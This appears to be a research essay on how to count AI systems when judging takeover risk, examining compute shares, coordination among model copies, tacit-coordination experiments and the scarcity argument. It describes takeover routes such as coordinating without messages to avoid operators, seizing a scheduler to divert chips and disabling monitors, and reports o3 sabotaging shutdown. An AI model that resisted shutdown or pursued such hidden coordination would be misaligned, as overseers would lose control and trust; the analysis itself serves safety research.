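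The two agents had the same weights and could read the same messages, but their instructions gave them opposing aims. On Hao and Ho's definitions, they would be one self if "I" meant the weights and two if it meant the goal. Prices suggest that the agents bargained for their clients, since a stronger buyer seems to have held prices down. The average price was $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, compared with $24.18 when Opus sold to the weaker model Haiku in other runs.

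It is harder to rule out that two copies favoured each other. The price of $65 is exactly halfway between the offer and the asking price, where two friendly agents might settle, but ordinary hagglers often settle there too. People rated the deals fair on average, but they gave almost identical ratings to deals by Haiku, which did worse for its clients, so their ratings would probably not reveal a small favour between copies. In another sale, the seller's agent was pleased that some ping-pong balls were going to "a fellow Claude".

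*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simpler games, most of the nine models tested cooperated more when told that the other player was similar to them, mainly for self-interested reasons. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) also found that models changed how much they cooperated when told they were playing against themselves.

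Both bicycle agents belong in Opus 4.5's compute share, and a flaw in the model could affect them both. If Opus gave in too easily to hard-luck stories, for example, any seller in the market could have lost money to the cowboy. The agents would then share an error even though their aims were opposed. If training had also left Opus with a hidden tendency to steer customers towards one payment company, the two agents would still be rivals over the price, but both would recommend that company, and so would the agents of the other 67 people. This would be correlated behaviour, in which instances act alike because of their training, without discussing it.

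## Counting the instances that act together

Instances whose training makes them all recommend the same payment company don't need one another to do so. In coordination, what each instance does depends on what it expects the others to do. Instances form a coordinated group when they meet three conditions:

1. They have a common aim, at least for the moment.
2. They can match their actions, through messages, shared memory or a choice so obvious that each can expect the others to make it.
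3. They can turn compute to that aim.

The instances in a coordinated group can run different models on different companies' chips. The two Claude agents that haggled over a bicycle were not a coordinated group, because they had opposed aims. Copies of an open-weight model in a hospital and a shop would not be one either if they had the same hidden aim but no way to act on it together.

An instance can direct compute toward an aim by using part of its own processing, by starting more instances or by instructing the software that assigns chips to jobs. A group may therefore direct far more compute than it runs on. Suppose 100 agents run on 50 H100e and manage a developer's experiments, which occupy 200,000 H100e. The agents run on 0.0003% of a world total of 16 million H100e. If they can change what the experiments do, they can direct 1.25% of that total.

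### Groups that people direct

A person or company sets up most of today's coordinated groups, chooses their aim, builds the channels between the agents and can stop the work. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), a group of about 10,000 agents that OpenAI ran that month took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or as many hours as a full-time employee works in about 440 years.

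OpenAI's agents had a common aim and the compute to pursue it. If each needed one H100e, the group's share was:

10,000 ÷ 16,000,000 = 0.06%

The figure of 16 million is the estimate for the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year after that, it reached about 31 million by September, and the share was 0.03%.

The assumption of one H100e per agent could be too high or too low. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in autumn 2025 imply that an H100e produced about 460 tokens a second. At that rate, one H100e could run nine agents writing 50 tokens a second each, which would bring the group's share below 0.01%. But larger models need more compute per token, and OpenAI may have used one of its largest. Even at ten H100e per agent, the group would use only 0.6% of the 16 million H100e. The 10,000 agents may also not all have run at the same time, which would make the share smaller.

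If each agent used one H100e, the group used about 0.6% of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A single developer could run more than a hundred such groups at once, each with a different aim, so the developer's share of compute is a poor guide to the size of any one group.

Other groups might form against their operators' wishes. A thief could run agents on stolen cloud accounts, for example, although a person would still be directing them. The takeover debate is mainly about groups whose aim no person chose. Such a group could develop from a directed one. If the agents working on a mathematical problem came to share a different aim, they could pursue it with the message system and hardware they already had.

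### Counting agents by their goals

Lawyers face a similar counting problem when an AI agent causes harm and a court has to decide who is responsible. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes two tasks. "Thin" identification traces each action to a human who can be held responsible for it. "Thick" identification divides AIs into agents with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that caused the harm.

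They begin with a story set in 2030. A householder lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on GPT-7 and sends small Qwen agents to examine nearby routers, while Amazon's Alexa works with the swarm. Three months later two FBI agents arrive, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved one of the connections. The original Claude and its copies could be one agent or 18. The GPT and Qwen instances could be separate agents or parts of the same one.

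Arbel and colleagues propose counting instances as one agent if they behave as though a single coherent set of beliefs and desires were guiding them. This criterion doesn't depend on the hardware or on whether the instances are conscious.

An example with human twins shows why instances that share goals should be counted together. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever she or her twin, Betty, does something wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna would willingly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty carried on. The law could then deter them only by punishing both, so for this purpose they count as one agent.

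Copies of a model raise the same issue, since they may be rivals if each one's goals refer to itself. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt stated that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models' behavior depends partly on whether other copies would survive, though it doesn't show that the copies would work together.

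Counting AIs by their goals gives a different answer from counting coordinated groups. A court might count two copies with the same goal as one agent, but without a way to coordinate their actions, they couldn't carry out a plan together. AIs with different goals could still form a group for as long as the same action helped them all. For example, two AIs that disagreed about everything else might both benefit from disabling the same monitoring system.

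#### Sharing control of compute

An AI can do nothing without compute. Arbel and colleagues infer that an AI would share full control of its compute only with AIs it was confident had the same goals, since any other AI might use the compute for something else.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to provide for "algorithmic corporations", companies that humans own and AIs run. Each corporation would hold property, including compute, and could act only through a secure digital key. The AI with the key could give a trusted copy broad powers and let a less trusted one spend no more than $100. A corporation that gave control to the wrong AIs would lose its money and compute and go out of business. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving corporation to pursue one coherent set of goals. If they are right, a public register of the corporations and records of the compute each one held would come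 close to a count of compute by group.

Nobody has tested this prediction in a real market, and it depends on how well AIs can judge one another's goals. Arbel and colleagues accept that an AI might not know even its own goals. They rely on competition to remove the corporations that judge badly, which could take a long time. The prediction also applies only to the AIs that control a corporation. The corporation could employ AIs with other goals, just as a shop can employ workers who don't share its founder's ambitions, and in return, let them use some of its resources. The chips running those AIs would serve the corporation's goal even though the AIs didn't share it.

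A deceptive AI could also run a corporation lawfully until it was strong enough to attack. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts could seize its assets and that other corporations, which profit from trade and order, would have reason to help stop it. But several corporations might be planning the attack together, and a register would list them separately. The proposal makes it hard for an unregistered AI to buy compute, but a group that secretly diverted the operators' chips it already ran on wouldn't have to buy any, and the register wouldn't reveal it.

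### Matching actions without messages

Operators can read messages, so a group that wanted to stay hidden would benefit from coordinating without sending any. People can sometimes do this. Two strangers who win a prize only if they name the same number between 1 and 100 often choose 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points.

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on this ability. They used 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, each of which had involved around 50 people. In one version the players simply picked an option. In another, they scored only if they picked the same option as an unseen partner. The measure of success was:

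score = number of options × chance that two randomly chosen players agree

Suppose six of ten players choose the first of five options, three choose the second and one chooses the third. Two players picked at random then agree 40% of the time, and the score is 2. Random choices would give about 1, and complete agreement would give 5. The table shows average scores for people, three Llama models with 70 billion weights each and two Qwen models with 72 billion each.

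| Players | Amsterdam, free choice | Amsterdam, asked to match | Nottingham, free choice | Nottingham, asked to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 2.18 |
| Llama | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.50 |
| Qwen | 1.77 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 2.14 |

When asked to match, the models did about as well as people or better. But the request raised people's scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham, and the models' scores by only 0.15 to 0.29. Most of the models' agreement was already there without the request, so it looks more like correlated behaviour than an effort to predict a partner.

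Aharon and colleagues report that groups of models coordinated substantially better when restricted to one family, because their answers varied less. They write that people still beat single-family groups in Nottingham when asked to match, but Llama scores higher in the table, so the comparison with people is less certain than the one between mixed and single-family groups. Each family included several versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much better exact copies would do.

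The models' mistakes show that a model may not pick the option that seems obvious to people. Given a choice of Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people trying to match chose Florida. The models tended to take the first option, which was a poor strategy because the order varied. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b often reasoned at length before choosing the first option.

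Aharon and colleagues also tried a game with partly conflicting interests. Two players separately decided which of them should get each of several discs. If they agreed, that player received the disc's value, and if they disagreed, both lost a fifth of it. Pairs of students earned 51.5 points between them on average. When a language model played one side against the students' recorded choices, the pair earned about 61. The model gave up some discs and avoided disagreements that would have lost both players points. This skill is useful for AIs that have different aims but could gain from a bargain.

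#### When the members must act differently

Some joint tasks are harder for copies that act alike. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied groups of ten copies of one model that had to guess numbers adding up to a hidden target. The copies could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 83 and every copy guesses 8, the total is 80. If every copy then guesses 9, the total is 90, and the group could alternate between these totals indefinitely. To reach 83, the copies must make different guesses, such as seven guessing 8 and three guessing 9.

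Riedl tried the task with basic instructions, with a different invented personality for each copy, and with personalities plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. The table gives the percentage of groups that found the target.

| Model | Basic instructions | Personalities | Personalities and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
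| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% |

GPT-4.1, the main model in the study, had no significant difference in success between the three conditions. But when the copies were instructed to think about others, the guesses of any three of them predicted the group's next error better, so the copies were behaving more like a connected group. Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the other players were doing, and Riedl had to add an instruction to stop this.

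Riedl did not test people, but earlier research found that human groups could solve the task reliably by settling into different roles. In Riedl's tests with 3 to 15 copies of GPT-4.1, each extra copy reduced the odds of success by about 8%, so the odds for 15 copies were about 37% of the odds for three. Larger human groups also find the task harder. Each group contained copies of a single model, so the study can't show whether a mixture of models would have done worse.

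Both studies gave the players an aim and told them that they were in a game. Members of a hidden group would have to discover who shared their aim, choose when to act and avoid their operators' attention. One early move could expose the whole group, whereas a player who guesses wrong in these games usually scores nothing. The games also required no control over compute. They are evidence only about the ability to match actions on small tasks. Many of the models tested are well behind those of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence that current models would fail.

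### The balance-of-power objection

Karnofsky argued that if AIs around the world had aims different from humanity's and were willing to act together, the important comparison would be between their total number and resources and those of humans. He was answering the objection to his argument about numbers that AIs belonging to many companies and governments would keep one another in check. On this view, the count should include every cooperating AI, whoever built it. If one laboratory had 10% of the world's compute and a rival had 5%, and their AIs were on the same side, their combined share would be 15%.

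The reply's reasoning is sound, but it assumes that the AIs would cooperate. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) provides some evidence that AIs can show concern for AIs from other developers, since eight models from six companies acted to protect another model without being told to. But protecting another model is very different from joining it in a plan against humans.

#### Trust between AIs with different owners

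One critic asked how AIs with different owners could come to trust each other. An AI that emailed another company's AI to suggest a rebellion might reach a human investigator pretending to be an AI, and the company could read the mailbox. Two AIs might trust each other more if they could inspect each other's code, but their owners have no reason to allow this. Each owner can examine its own AI with every tool available. The critic concluded that most methods AIs could use to establish trust would also help humans oversee them.

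Karnofsky answered that nobody should take effective oversight tools for granted. The critic replied that the argument did not depend on how good the tools were, because if it is hard for a human to find out what an AI is really trying to do, it is probably hard for another AI too.

That is convincing for AIs from different developers but less so for copies. A copy can use its own likely choice to predict another's, which gives it information that a human investigator lacks. It would still need to know that it was dealing with a copy and that the other copy's instructions had not given it a different aim. A focal point would also avoid the problem of intercepted email, though the experiments suggest that models from different families are worse at finding one.

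#### Owners who watch

The same critic expected companies to monitor their AIs effectively with other AIs. The greater danger would then be an economy of AI-run companies pursuing their own interests at humanity's expense, without any alliance between the AIs of different companies. In Karnofsky's scenario, monitors could join the group they are supposed to watch. Monitors could also miss a plot they had no part in, because leading models from rival developers often make the same errors. Even so, a group that had to deceive many owners at once would have many more chances of being caught than a group inside one company.

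#### AIs as rivals

AIs might also threaten one another. Another critic imagined AIs with incompatible goals, such as two that each want to fill the world with a different kind of paperclip. If both wait until they can defeat humanity together, each has a 50% chance of winning the fight between them that follows. If only one attacks early, it has a 51% chance and the other has 10%. If both attack early, each has 20%. The alliance collapses because each AI has a better chance if it attacks early, whatever the other does.

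With these numbers, betrayal is only just worthwhile. If other AIs punished betrayal enough that attacking a partner that waited gave 49% instead of 51%, both partners would do better to wait, provided each expected the other to wait too. AIs that could settle for part of what they wanted would have even more reason to keep a bargain.

Rivalry also affects when an AI would attack. The critic's model divides an AI's chance of defeating humanity by the number of competing AIs. Suppose the chance before this division starts at 1% and doubles every year. If the number of AIs grows by half each year, starting from one, the AI's overall chance after three years is 8% ÷ 3.4, or 2.4%, so it gains by waiting. If the number triples each year, its overall chance falls to 8% ÷ 27, or 0.3%, so it does best to attack immediately. In that case, people would probably see many failed attempts before a successful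 one.

Together these arguments make a worldwide alliance of AIs look much harder to form than Karnofsky suggests in his reply. They are weaker against a group of copies inside one company, which have the same owner, may already have ways to communicate and are less likely to have conflicting goals.

### Hidden and potential members

A company knows roughly how many agents it has on a project and which chips they use, but a group that formed against its operators' wishes would have every reason to hide its members. Investigators would have to infer an instance's aim from what it does, and a saboteur and a careless programmer might write the same faulty line of code. Arbel and colleagues point out that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

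A group's membership can also change faster than anyone can count it. An agent can start a thousand others for a ten-minute job and then close them all. Similarly, the Qwen agents in the story had vanished before the investigation began. Over a longer period, an operator might replace an agent's weights, instructions and memory one by one while the agent kept working towards the same goal. A monthly estimate of chips works reasonably well for a developer but could miss a group that existed for an afternoon.

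Instances that have not yet joined a group are the hardest members to count. In the invented example of the chatbot, the group working on an engineering project used 0.01% of the world's compute and the whole chatbot used 6%. If every other instance would join the group on seeing a particular signal, the group's potential share is 600 times its current share, even though it has exchanged no messages with the other instances and every chip is still running the same work. Before the signal, the operators' records would look the same whether or not the other instances were ready to join.

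An operator could look for potential members by posing as another AI and inviting instances to join a plan. If none of 1,000 instances accepted, the usual statistical rule would put the true acceptance rate below 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Among two million running instances, that would allow up to 6,000 members. This estimate is also reliable only if the instances believe the invitation is real. If they all recognised the test, they might all decline, and the operator would count zero even if many would accept a real invitation.

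## How the choice of unit changes the scarcity argument

An operator may never learn how many instances would join a hidden group, but the number of chips those instances run on limits the group's size. The table below applies each unit to the same stock of chips at the end of 2025, mostly using OpenAI as the example. The fleet sizes are medians from Epoch AI, and the world total is 16 million H100e, assuming a one-quarter delay between sale and use.

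| Unit | Calculation | H100e | Share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group of 10,000 agents | 10,000 × 1 | 10,000 | 0.06% | Each agent uses one H100e |
| Inference on OpenAI's models | 1,743,000 × ½ + 436,000 | 1,307,000 | 8.2% | Half the fleet serves customers, and Microsoft's hosting adds 25% of the fleet |
| OpenAI's own fleet | 1,743,000 | 1,743,000 | 10.9% | The power that OpenAI disclosed excludes cooling |
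| OpenAI's fleet plus Microsoft's hosting | 1,743,000 × 1.25 | 2,179,000 | 13.6% | Hosting is at the high estimate, and the fleet figure leaves it out |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1,743,000 + 1,190,000 | 2,933,000 | 18.3% | OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's power is accurate |
| The five largest developers | 1,743,000 + 1,583,000 + 1,190,000 + 996,000 + 615,000 | 6,127,000 | 38.3% | Google's and Meta's labs use about half of their parents' chips |

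The shares run from 0.06% to 38%, a factor of about 600. The rows overlap, so adding them would count many chips several times. The first row treats a group like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026 as if it ran on the chips of 2025, so that it is comparable with the others.

The 8.2% covers a range of OpenAI models, so any single model had less. Adding OpenAI's models on Azure would raise the five developers' figure to 41%. Assuming a two-quarter delay and a world total of 12 million, inference on OpenAI's models alone would account for 10.9%.

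### Testing the third premise

The scarcity argument has three premises: (1) an AI system would need a large share of the world's compute to overpower humanity, (2) compute is scarce and contested, and (3) no single system has such a share or could soon gain it. To test premise 3, suppose that a large share means 10%.

#### Small groups and divided copies

A group of 10,000 agents would have to grow 160-fold to reach 10%. If it had to pay for the extra chips, scarcity would be a real obstacle. Epoch AI cites prices of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour for one H100e on long contracts in August 2025. At $1.50, a year's rent for 10% of the world's compute would be:

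1,600,000 × 8,760 hours × $1.50 = $21 billion

That is more than OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in all of 2025. A group of agents could hardly outspend OpenAI unnoticed, and it would have to bid against other customers for the same chips. Premise 2 therefore supports premise 3, as its defenders intend, when a group has to buy its compute, but much less when the group takes over chips that someone else is paying for.

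The scarcity argument also holds when a model has many copies that can't act together. OpenAI's models ran on about 8% of the world's compute, but that compute served a huge number of separate conversations. A model's share of compute measures the size of one AI system in the sense premise 3 requires only if the copies have a common aim and can pursue it together.

#### One model across several clouds

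OpenAI's most heavily used model may have had only about 4% of the world's compute, well below 10%. But premise 3 also requires that the model could not soon gain more. If it had run on OpenAI's whole fleet, its share would have been at least 10.9%, or 13.6% if it had also used all of Microsoft's hosting chips.

The model's compute would have more than tripled without anyone buying a chip, so a chip shortage would not have prevented this. It didn't happen because OpenAI had other uses for its fleet and Microsoft made its own decisions about hosting. These are weaker protections than scarcity because people can change their minds, and because a company might let an AI system help it decide how to use its chips. The scarcity argument is therefore weaker for a single popular model than the 4% figure suggests.

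#### Fast-growing developers

OpenAI's fleet was close to the 10% line at the end of 2025, but its 90% interval extended well to both sides, so it could have been above or below the line. A defender of the scarcity argument can answer that a fleet is not one AI system. According to Epoch AI, a lab with a million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time. But that answer counts compute by model instead of by developer, and a model can expand to use the rest of the fleet.

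Growth makes the developer's share harder to dismiss. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that the two companies were taking about 30% of the compute added that year and would take 40% to 50% in 2027. He used round figures of 30 GW for the power that the whole world would add in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028. If the two companies take 30% in 2026 and 45% in each of the next two years, their part of the additions is:

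(9 + 22.5 + 31.5) ÷ 150 = 42%

If they take 75% in 2028, it rises to 56%. Patel's forecast of a majority therefore depends heavily on what they can buy in 2028. But newer chips do more computing per watt, which would raise the compute share of companies that buy late.

He also said the main obstacle was the cost of outbidding other buyers. Compute then cost about $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and almost anyone could make money at that price by serving an open-weight model. To take 70% or more of new compute, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay perhaps $25 million to $50 million per megawatt a year. They could afford this only if their models kept earning far more per megawatt than other companies' models. If regulation or safety concerns led them to hold back their best models, they would earn less and lose some of the bidding. Scarcity may therefore slow the two companies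 down, but it also favours whoever can pay the most, which at present is these two companies.

#### Cooperation across developers

Premise 3 clearly fails if AIs from different developers act as one system. The five developers together had nearly four times the 10% threshold used in this test. The two smallest, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI, together had 1,611,000 H100e, or just over 10%, so on the median estimates any two of the five would have exceeded the threshold.

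Cooperation would also undermine premise 2's support for premise 3. Competition for chips limits each company because its rivals get the chips it fails to buy. If the AIs of two rival companies were secretly on the same side, they would gain whichever company bought the chips. The companies would still be short of chips, but the shortage would no longer keep the group of cooperating AIs small.

The 38% share is the largest in the table and the one with the least evidence that it belongs to a single system. Counting it as one system's share assumes cooperation between AIs with different owners, which nobody has observed on such a scale. The figure also includes research chips and chips running models that might not join.

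### Three questions behind one percentage

People use a compute share to judge how much compute could act together, how much someone could divert from its current work, and how much someone else could switch off. These three amounts differ even for one company.

| Question | What to count | OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute could act together? | Instances in a coordinated group | Unknown, but up to 8.2% if every instance serving customers joined |
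| How much could the developer divert? | Chips under its operational control | Up to 10.9% |
| How much could someone else switch off? | Chips that belong to other companies | Nearly all of the 13.6% |

Instances can act together only if they are willing and able to cooperate, but the compute they run on can be diverted without their agreement. A misaligned AI that took over OpenAI's scheduler would not need to persuade the company's other models, because it could stop them and load something else in their place. It could use the research half of the fleet, which the 8.2% figure leaves out, but not the Microsoft hosting chips counted in that figure. Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, could divert those chips, which made up about 2.7% of the world's compute.

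The power to switch chips off lies mostly with their owners. OpenAI and Anthropic had 18% of the world's compute but rented nearly all of it, so an outside company could switch it off. DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI had another 20%, and their parent companies owned nearly all of it. Outside companies therefore owned about half of the five developers' combined 38%.

Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute, so together they could stop much of the world's AI computing. But two of them, Google and Meta, would have to act against their own labs, and switching off all of a company's chips would also stop the work of customers unconnected to the danger.

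Forecasts can confuse the compute that earns a company revenue with the compute it controls. Patel counts the Amazon chips that serve Claude as Anthropic's compute because Anthropic records the revenue. That is reasonable for analyzing the companies' finances, but less suitable for his conclusion that the two labs will control most of the world's usable compute, since Anthropic probably can't move those chips to other work.

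### Potential and actual groups

An actual group consists of the instances that are coordinating now. A potential group also includes every instance that could join. The potential group gives an upper bound, while the actual group gives the present figure. The share after a call to join can be anywhere between them:

new share = *a* + *r* × (*p* − *a*)

Here *a* is the actual group's share, *p* is the potential group's share, and *r* is the fraction of the remaining compute used by instances that join. Suppose the 10,000 agents, which use 0.06% of compute, call on all the other instances of OpenAI's models to join them, so that the potential group's share is 8.2%.

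| Fraction that joins | New share |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 100% | 8.2% |

An operator that sent 1,000 instances a convincing invitation to join and received no acceptances could be fairly confident that the first row applies. Without such a test, the compute data give no reason to prefer one row over another. A group that controlled the scheduler could also exceed the upper bound by diverting chips from instances that refused to join.

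Reporting the potential group as the actual one would overstate the group's present size by a factor of about 130. It would also count a copy that books hotel rooms as part of a plot. A similar mistake is possible with people. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. A commenter replied that one can define a group of people who own more than 99% of the world's wealth. These people could take over the world if they united, but they don't, largely because they aren't coordinated. The commenter thought AIs might be just as divided. Dung answered that a united group with enough power and no concern for anyone else probably would try to take control, and that without unity the outcome was hard to predict. Both arguments depend on whether the group is coordinated, which its share of wealth or compute doesn't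 show.

The number of copies can mislead in the same way. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that about 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were probably running at any given time in August 2025. If each instance counts as one mind, that is as many as a small nation has. But Yudkowsky and Soares add that such fleets "aren't all working in harmony", so the 200,000 were a potential group rather than a coordinated one.

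The reverse error is to report a coordinated group's current size as its upper bound. A union committee of 12 people might be able to call 5,000 workers out on strike. It would be wrong to report 5,000 strikers on an ordinary day, but an employer who prepared for a strike by only 12 would badly underestimate its possible size. A regulator would make the same mistake by ignoring a group of agents because it used 0.06% of the world's compute, if the other copies were ready to join.

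Such errors might make a conflict more likely. In the discussion of Dung's paper, the first commenter argued that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a negotiated settlement would, so powerful AIs would have reason to trade with people instead of attacking them. Another commenter answered that each side will refuse a settlement worse than what it expects to win by fighting. If the AIs think they have a 99% chance of winning and people think their own chance is 50%, the two sides together expect 149% of what there is to win, and no division can satisfy both. Such different expectations could arise if the AIs counted on every copy joining while people counted only the group they could see.

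### How large a dangerous share would be

Nobody has established how much of the world's compute an AI system would need to overpower humanity. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the research organisation EleutherAI, models whether people keep control of AIs that help to build other AIs. It sets its threshold for high risk at 10%, a level EleutherAI says it chose "somewhat arbitrarily". That 10% is a share of the AI labour that goes into building AI, not of chips, so a group that held key research jobs could reach it with far less than a tenth of the world's compute.

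There is no agreed threshold, so premise 3 is worth testing at several levels. The costs below use the same rental price of $1.50 an hour.

| Share needed | H100e | Annual rent | Units above the line at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 160,000 | $2.1 billion | Everything in the table of shares except the group of agents |
| 10% | 1,600,000 | $21 billion | OpenAI's fleet, narrowly, and every larger unit |
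| 50% | 8,000,000 | $105 billion | None |

If the threshold is 1% of compute, the argument depends almost entirely on whether copies can act together. A single OpenAI model with 4% had four times the necessary compute, so a defender of the argument would have to show that its copies were divided and would stay that way. The 10,000 agents were still far below 1%. But if the potential group held 8.2%, the agents would have passed 1% if joined by instances with about 12% of the group's remaining compute.

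Small changes in the unit or the data can change whether a share exceeds a 10% threshold. OpenAI's fleet was above 10% and inference on its models was below it, but with a world total of 12 million, both were above. Anyone who puts the dangerous share near 10% should therefore be cautious about calling premise 3 true or false.

With a threshold of 50%, premise 3 was true of every unit in the table at the end of 2025, including all five developers together. But if the five developers' compute had then grown a third faster than the world's stock, as Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI and Anthropic, their combined share would have risen from 38% to 51% in a year. A higher threshold also makes premise 1 harder to defend, even as it makes premise 3 easier, because a defender who chooses 50% has to explain why a smaller share would not be enough.

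### Absolute numbers and relative share

Premise 1 assumes that an AI system's share of compute is the right thing to measure. Another view is that the system needs a certain number of copies, and that the amount of compute everyone else has matters little. Karnofsky's argument from numbers is closer to the second view. He thought a fairly modest amount of property that was safe from shutdown could house a huge population of AIs, which could earn money, recruit people, develop weapons and break into other computers.

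He described several ways for AIs to get such a base. Human allies could rent the servers in their own names, so that the site looked like an ordinary business. The AIs could deceive a company into thinking its servers were doing profitable work while the AIs used them for their own plans. They could also make a deal with a government. In each case the chips would legally belong to people, which would make the danger hard for the authorities to recognise.

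A small share of compute can run many copies of an AI system. Karnofsky assumed that one copy of a human-level AI would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. On that assumption, 1% of the compute at the end of 2025, or 160,000 H100e, could run about 3.2 million copies at the chips' peak speed, or 320,000 at a tenth of it. Later reasoning models may need much more compute, so these figures could be far too high. But if a few hundred thousand copies are enough, premise 1 becomes weaker as the world builds more chips. The same 160,000 H100e would be 0.4% of the 42 million that might be running at the end of 2026, so the system's share would have fallen by more than half even though the system was no less capable.

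Karnofsky thought a low share could be dangerous. If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's computers, one escaped AI would find plenty of hardware and little competition for it. It could break into a few servers, recruit some people and start renting more servers. This scenario fits the present market poorly, since companies already compete for AI chips, but it shows that a small share is reassuring only if something stops the share from growing.

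Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will be limited by their numbers at all. They argue that once a computer can do something, it can soon do it on a huge scale, so there would be little time between AIs becoming clever enough to take over with a million instances and a million instances running. They also expect AIs to become much more capable than people, in which case neither a headcount nor a compute share would measure their power well.

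The main reply is that rivals and defenders would be using the rest of the compute. The commenter who disputed Dung's argument compared this to inventing a gun, which gives its owner little power over others who also have guns. As more people and companies get capable AIs, an attacker needs more ability to succeed. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay about AI takeover, argued that if vastly superhuman AIs arrive several years after AIs about as good as people at research and computer security, they will appear in a world that already has those earlier systems. On this view, 320,000 copies might be unremarkable in a world with 30 million AIs, even if they might be overwhelming in a world without any others.

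The reply works only if enough of the other AIs are on people's side. *The Polarity Problem* describes a case where a superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If only one such AI exists, humanity has roughly a 10% chance of safety. If there are many, about a tenth should be aligned. These could join coalitions, as small states do, so humanity might survive even though most of the AIs are not aligned.

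That advantage depends on the AIs' alignment being at least partly independent. With 20 independent AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If the AIs are so alike that either all of them are aligned or none are, the chance falls back to 10%. Counting them as 20 separate systems would then make the world look safer than it is. Both the size of the attacking group and whether the rest of the world's compute counts as a defence therefore depend on which AIs would act together.

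Even defenders with aligned AIs may not use most of their compute for defence. One argument for relative share, called the strategy-stealing assumption, is that if people and aligned AIs have 99% of the world's resources and a misaligned AI has 1%, the larger side can copy whatever the smaller one does and keep roughly its 99%. But the smaller side may devote everything to the contest while the larger side writes emails and recommends videos. If the misaligned side has a share *s* and the defenders commit a fraction *d* of the rest, the misaligned side's part of the compute in use for the contest is:

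*s* ÷ (*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*))

With *s* at 1%, this is 9% if the defenders commit a tenth of their compute and 50% if they commit a hundredth. They could commit more if they noticed the danger in time, but extra compute would not remove all their disadvantages. For example, a misaligned AI could threaten people with an engineered disease, a threat people could not usefully make in return.

Karnofsky's position is closer to this reply than his protected-base scenario suggests. He expected the base to be most dangerous once AIs elsewhere started cooperating with it, including AIs that people relied on for defence. He later wrote that people should be optimistic by default if aligned AIs greatly outnumbered misaligned ones, though he accepted that a heavily outnumbered group might still cause a catastrophe.

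The better measure probably depends on the kind of attack. Relative share matters more in a long contest where both sides can respond, such as competing to buy chips or to find and repair security flaws. Absolute numbers matter more when an attack takes a fixed amount of work to prepare and defenders can't easily reverse it. If 100,000 copies could design a weapon for such an attack in a year, doubling the chips held by others would help only if someone used them to discover the plan or prepare a defence.
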